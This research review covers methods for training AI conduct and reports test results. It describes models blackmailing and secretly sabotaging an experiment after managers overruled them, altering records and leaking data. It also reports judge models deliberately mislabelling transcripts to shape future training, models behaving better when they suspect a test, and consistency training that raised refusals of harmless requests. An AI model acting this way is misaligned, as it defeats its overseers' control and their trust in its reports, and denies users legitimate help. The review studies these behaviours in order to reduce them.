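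The advice dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest set of near-test scenarios that gave the same result. But the two sets differ in how their responses were produced as well as in who faces the dilemma, so the reduction in data can't be attributed entirely to the new kind of scenario.

The different scenarios had a clearer benefit outside the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on scenarios close to the test improved results on the test more than it improved conduct elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker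 evidence than the experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. A response that simply doesn't blackmail anyone fits many rules, including "never email executives". A response that explains why blackmail would be wrong identifies the features that decide the case, which a label-flipping edit to a film review shows through the contrast between the two versions. In the experiment with scenarios close to the test, responses that reasoned openly about what was right lowered misconduct far more than responses that merely avoided it, which supports this explanation. However, the responses with open reasoning came from prompts with an extra instruction, so they may have differed in other ways too. The datasets contained no hidden chain of thought, so the reasoning here is the explanation that the user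 sees.

One of their system prompts comes closer to an edited pair, because the system prompt changed while the right response stayed the same. It told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which makes misconduct more common. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the researchers placed this prompt in front of them.

### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contains no examples of the tested situations. The text included blog posts, articles and other documents about the constitution, and fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator explains its decisions. Training on a large mixture of both lowered an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

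These documents change what the model expects of an AI system in general, whereas editing examples breaks the link between good conduct and one particular format. The change in expectations should matter most in formats that the other training left out. But the researchers aren't sure what the stories need to contain. Stories about psychological health reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

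The researchers also acknowledge that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but it has no systematic evidence of how they scale. The tests cover a finite set of scenarios, so a rate of zero in them doesn't guarantee a rate of zero elsewhere. The methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and the researchers don't believe they would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. Developers with different base models and training systems may get different results.

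### The same answer with and without a cue

The scenarios so far need a source of good responses. *Consistency training* uses the model itself as that source. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start from a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4". The *wrapped* prompt adds a misleading cue, for example that the user likes answer A. A model that follows this cue shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. For jailbreaks, the wrapper might be a role-play that surrounds a harmful request.

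Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, has two steps:

1. Record how the current model responds to the clean prompt.
2. Train the model to give that same response to the wrapped prompt.

The two prompts form a counterfactual pair in which the edit preserves the label. Because the model supplies the label, nobody has to write new responses when the model improves or the developer's guidelines change.

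Irpan and colleagues also tried making the model's internal computation the same, which they call activation consistency training (ACT). Let $h_{t,l}(p)$ be the activations, the numbers that the network computes, at token $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$, and let $h^0$ be the same quantity before training. The loss is the average over tokens and layers of

$$\lVert h_{t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^0_{t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2.$$

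This resembles the pair penalty for classifiers, but the clean-prompt side is frozen, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing its behaviour on the clean prompt. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts end with, because training on all tokens made the model unstable.

On multiple-choice questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, the open model Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and gained less, reaching 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 1.2 points with BCT and 2.5 points with ACT.

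The results for jailbreaks show larger gains but also a drawback. All figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the last two columns show how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
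| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The tests used only 105 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and 86 from XSTest, so the size of the increase in refusals is uncertain, but the increase on WildJailbreak is too large to be chance.

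The way Irpan and colleagues chose their training examples probably explains much of the over-refusal. They kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped. Every wrapper in the training data therefore came with a refusal, so the wrapper itself became a sign to refuse. The reward models that learned to penalize lists had a similar problem, because the edits had added lists only to losing answers. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the over-refusals, but they didn't test this.

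Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, the training can make it consistently unsafe, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their data. People still have to choose the prompts and design the wrappers.

### Cues that are sometimes right

Training a model to ignore a cue is right only if the cue carries no information, but a user who suggests an answer is sometimes correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested BCT, ACT and two related methods on the small open models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

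All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong by itself, it originally followed either kind of suggestion more than half the time, and after training it followed both far less often. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they randomized habitat along with scenery. About a fifth of the suggestions in the training data were correct, yet every version of the training loss is smallest when the model ignores every suggestion. Changing the targets to account for whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the effect without making it selective.

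The position of the cue also mattered. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. The edits had not varied the cue's position, and the models learned to resist the cue mostly where they had seen it.

They also ran a test similar to the held-out-edit test for text classifiers, using five kinds of cue that weren't in the training data, such as a planted earlier answer or a distracting fact. BCT barely changed how often Llama followed these cues. Larger models may generalize better, but the experiment didn't test this.

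*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other prompt changes, including personas introduced through examples, and conversations in which a user becomes increasingly frustrated. Covering more kinds of cue helps only if each cue is irrelevant, and an editor can easily get this wrong. In one example from Africa and Mani (2026), *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for higher returns. A person's risk tolerance is a reason to give different financial advice, though not reckless advice.

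Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The seven included BCT, ACT and methods that compare several answers to the same prompt. The training usually reduced reward hacking, but it increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to remove a fault that appears only in some answers or under some prompts, but reinforces a stable one. The models had been trained to be sycophantic, so the result is weaker evidence about models that behave well to begin with.

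### Whether variation can scale

The best argument for training conduct with synthetic scenarios is that it is easy to produce more of them. To produce documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide them into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each. Their largest collection had over 300 million tokens, and the blackmail rate was still falling as they added more.

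The post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for varying both the types of decision a model faces and the irrelevant circumstances around them. It uses the example of a network that recognizes forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines must interpolate to recognize one with four, while a network that has seen only three to five tines must extrapolate to recognize one with two. For a language model, the cases missing from training might be a user who argues that it should copy itself out of its developer's control, or a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its system prompt. The irrelevant circumstances would be length, setting and wording, as lighting and viewing angle are for forks. The post cites a 2016 project that trained a flying robot entirely in simulated rooms with widely varying textures, lighting and furniture, which greatly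 improved its flight in real rooms.

For features that someone has named, the amount of data needed seems manageable. Suppose the right conduct comes in two kinds, such as helping and refusing, and an editor sets ten two-valued features of each scenario by coin toss. By the earlier formula, about 1,200 scenarios keep every feature from agreeing with the right conduct more than 55% of the time. The near-test transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so 1,200 scenarios of that length would take about 3.6 million tokens, roughly the size of the advice dataset.

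However, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every situation in which an agent could misbehave. The post also suggests that a model trained to reach particular conclusions about its goals might discard them if it reasons well and notices that most of its other training rewards something else. The post includes no experiments on this point, and according to it, there is no clear account of what a "true goal" would be in a language model.

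### New scenarios in the summer of 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct beyond the original blackmail test. They wrote new simulated workplaces and ran models from six developers in them, with another AI model playing the people and computer systems that the tested model dealt with. A judge model classified 20 runs of each model in each scenario.

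In one scenario, managers have overruled a research agent that objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one of these runs, it replaced a file with zeros so that the training appeared to succeed but did nothing. In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding from investors a payment to himself. A third gives an agent evidence that its company is publishing a misleading safety claim.

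| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered company records for the founder | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

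The Claude models in the table, unlike Gemini, told the team whenever they interfered. A count of 8 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted each scenario until particular models failed in it, which favours some models over others. The table therefore shows that the failures recur but doesn't rank the models.

Anthropic had trained all three of these Claude models with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, but they still misbehaved in situations that its tests had not covered. In the research scenario, the models interfered because they had an ethical objection. Encouraging a model to reason about ethics doesn't by itself teach it who has the authority to decide. This training may not have caused the interference, though, since other developers' models also interfered.

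In an early version of the third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors and found the channel blocked. It then gave a frightened employee the evidence, told her that outside researchers were relying on the false claim, and drafted the message she posted. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act. Each step looks defensible by itself, and Lynch and colleagues say they have no automated judge that reliably detects this pattern. A developer who used an automated judge to filter training scenarios would probably let some of these responses through.

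### Judges of right conduct

Most of these methods rely on a model to decide which responses are good. Kutasov and colleagues found that filtering transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked worse than filtering with a specially instructed judge. They think the reward model was poor at identifying proper conduct in such situations.

A judge can also knowingly give the wrong label. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction because following it would have distressed AI systems or supported mass surveillance. Judges had to say whether the model had complied, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers made a counterfactual edit to the judge's prompt, changing only a sentence about how the labels would be used.

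Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the prompt included a sentence stating that non-compliant transcripts would be used as negative training examples. The rate was 16.7% when the sentence referred to compliant transcripts instead, and 27.8% without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the sentence was reversed. The written reasoning of some judges included the argument that an accurate label would train future models to stop refusing harmful requests.

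Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1%. The researchers had selected refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so these results don't show that the other two models are better judges than Claude models in general.

A stricter definition of compliance lowered Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in three quarters of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, it mislabelled 4.4%, while Sonnet 4.6 still mislabelled 26.7%. A refusal is better than a false label because a developer can send refused cases to people. But a training set without those cases would lack the contested scenarios, which are probably the most informative.

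### Recognizing a synthetic scenario

Editing generated scenarios can vary the tools, the name, the stakes and the person with the dilemma, but all the training examples are still synthetic. A model that can detect this could learn to behave well in generated scenarios but as before in real use, since that rule would fit all the training data. Similarly, a classifier can apply one rule to generated bird pictures and the opposite rule to photographs.

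Models can detect at least some of the tests they take. In its 2025 study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before acting in the blackmail scenario. Across 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be evaluations and 55.1% of those it judged to be real. Because the runs were sorted by what the model wrote rather than by an intervention, whatever led it to call the scenario real could also have led it to blackmail. Its written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its decision.

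Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal state directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so part of its perfect score depended on recognizing the test. But 7% is far below the 79% that its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had shown in 2025. Unless the suppression missed much of what the model recognized, most of the improvement didn't depend on recognizing the test.

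Models that recognize a possible evaluation don't always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the research scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Developers can remove the traces of synthetic generation they notice. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a list of things to avoid when writing scenarios: users who introduce themselves by name, long and tidy messages, system prompts that all begin the same way, claims that the model has abilities it can see it lacks, and overused surnames. A two-sample test, using a classifier trained to tell generated conversations from real ones, could find traces that nobody listed. But it needs comparable real conversations, which are rare for scenarios such as a user asking an email agent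 to accept its own replacement. A large language model might also detect differences that the classifier misses.

Requests for advice are easier to make realistic, because people do ask language models about difficult decisions at work. This could partly explain why three million tokens of advice improved conduct so widely, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure how easily models recognized either kind of scenario as synthetic.
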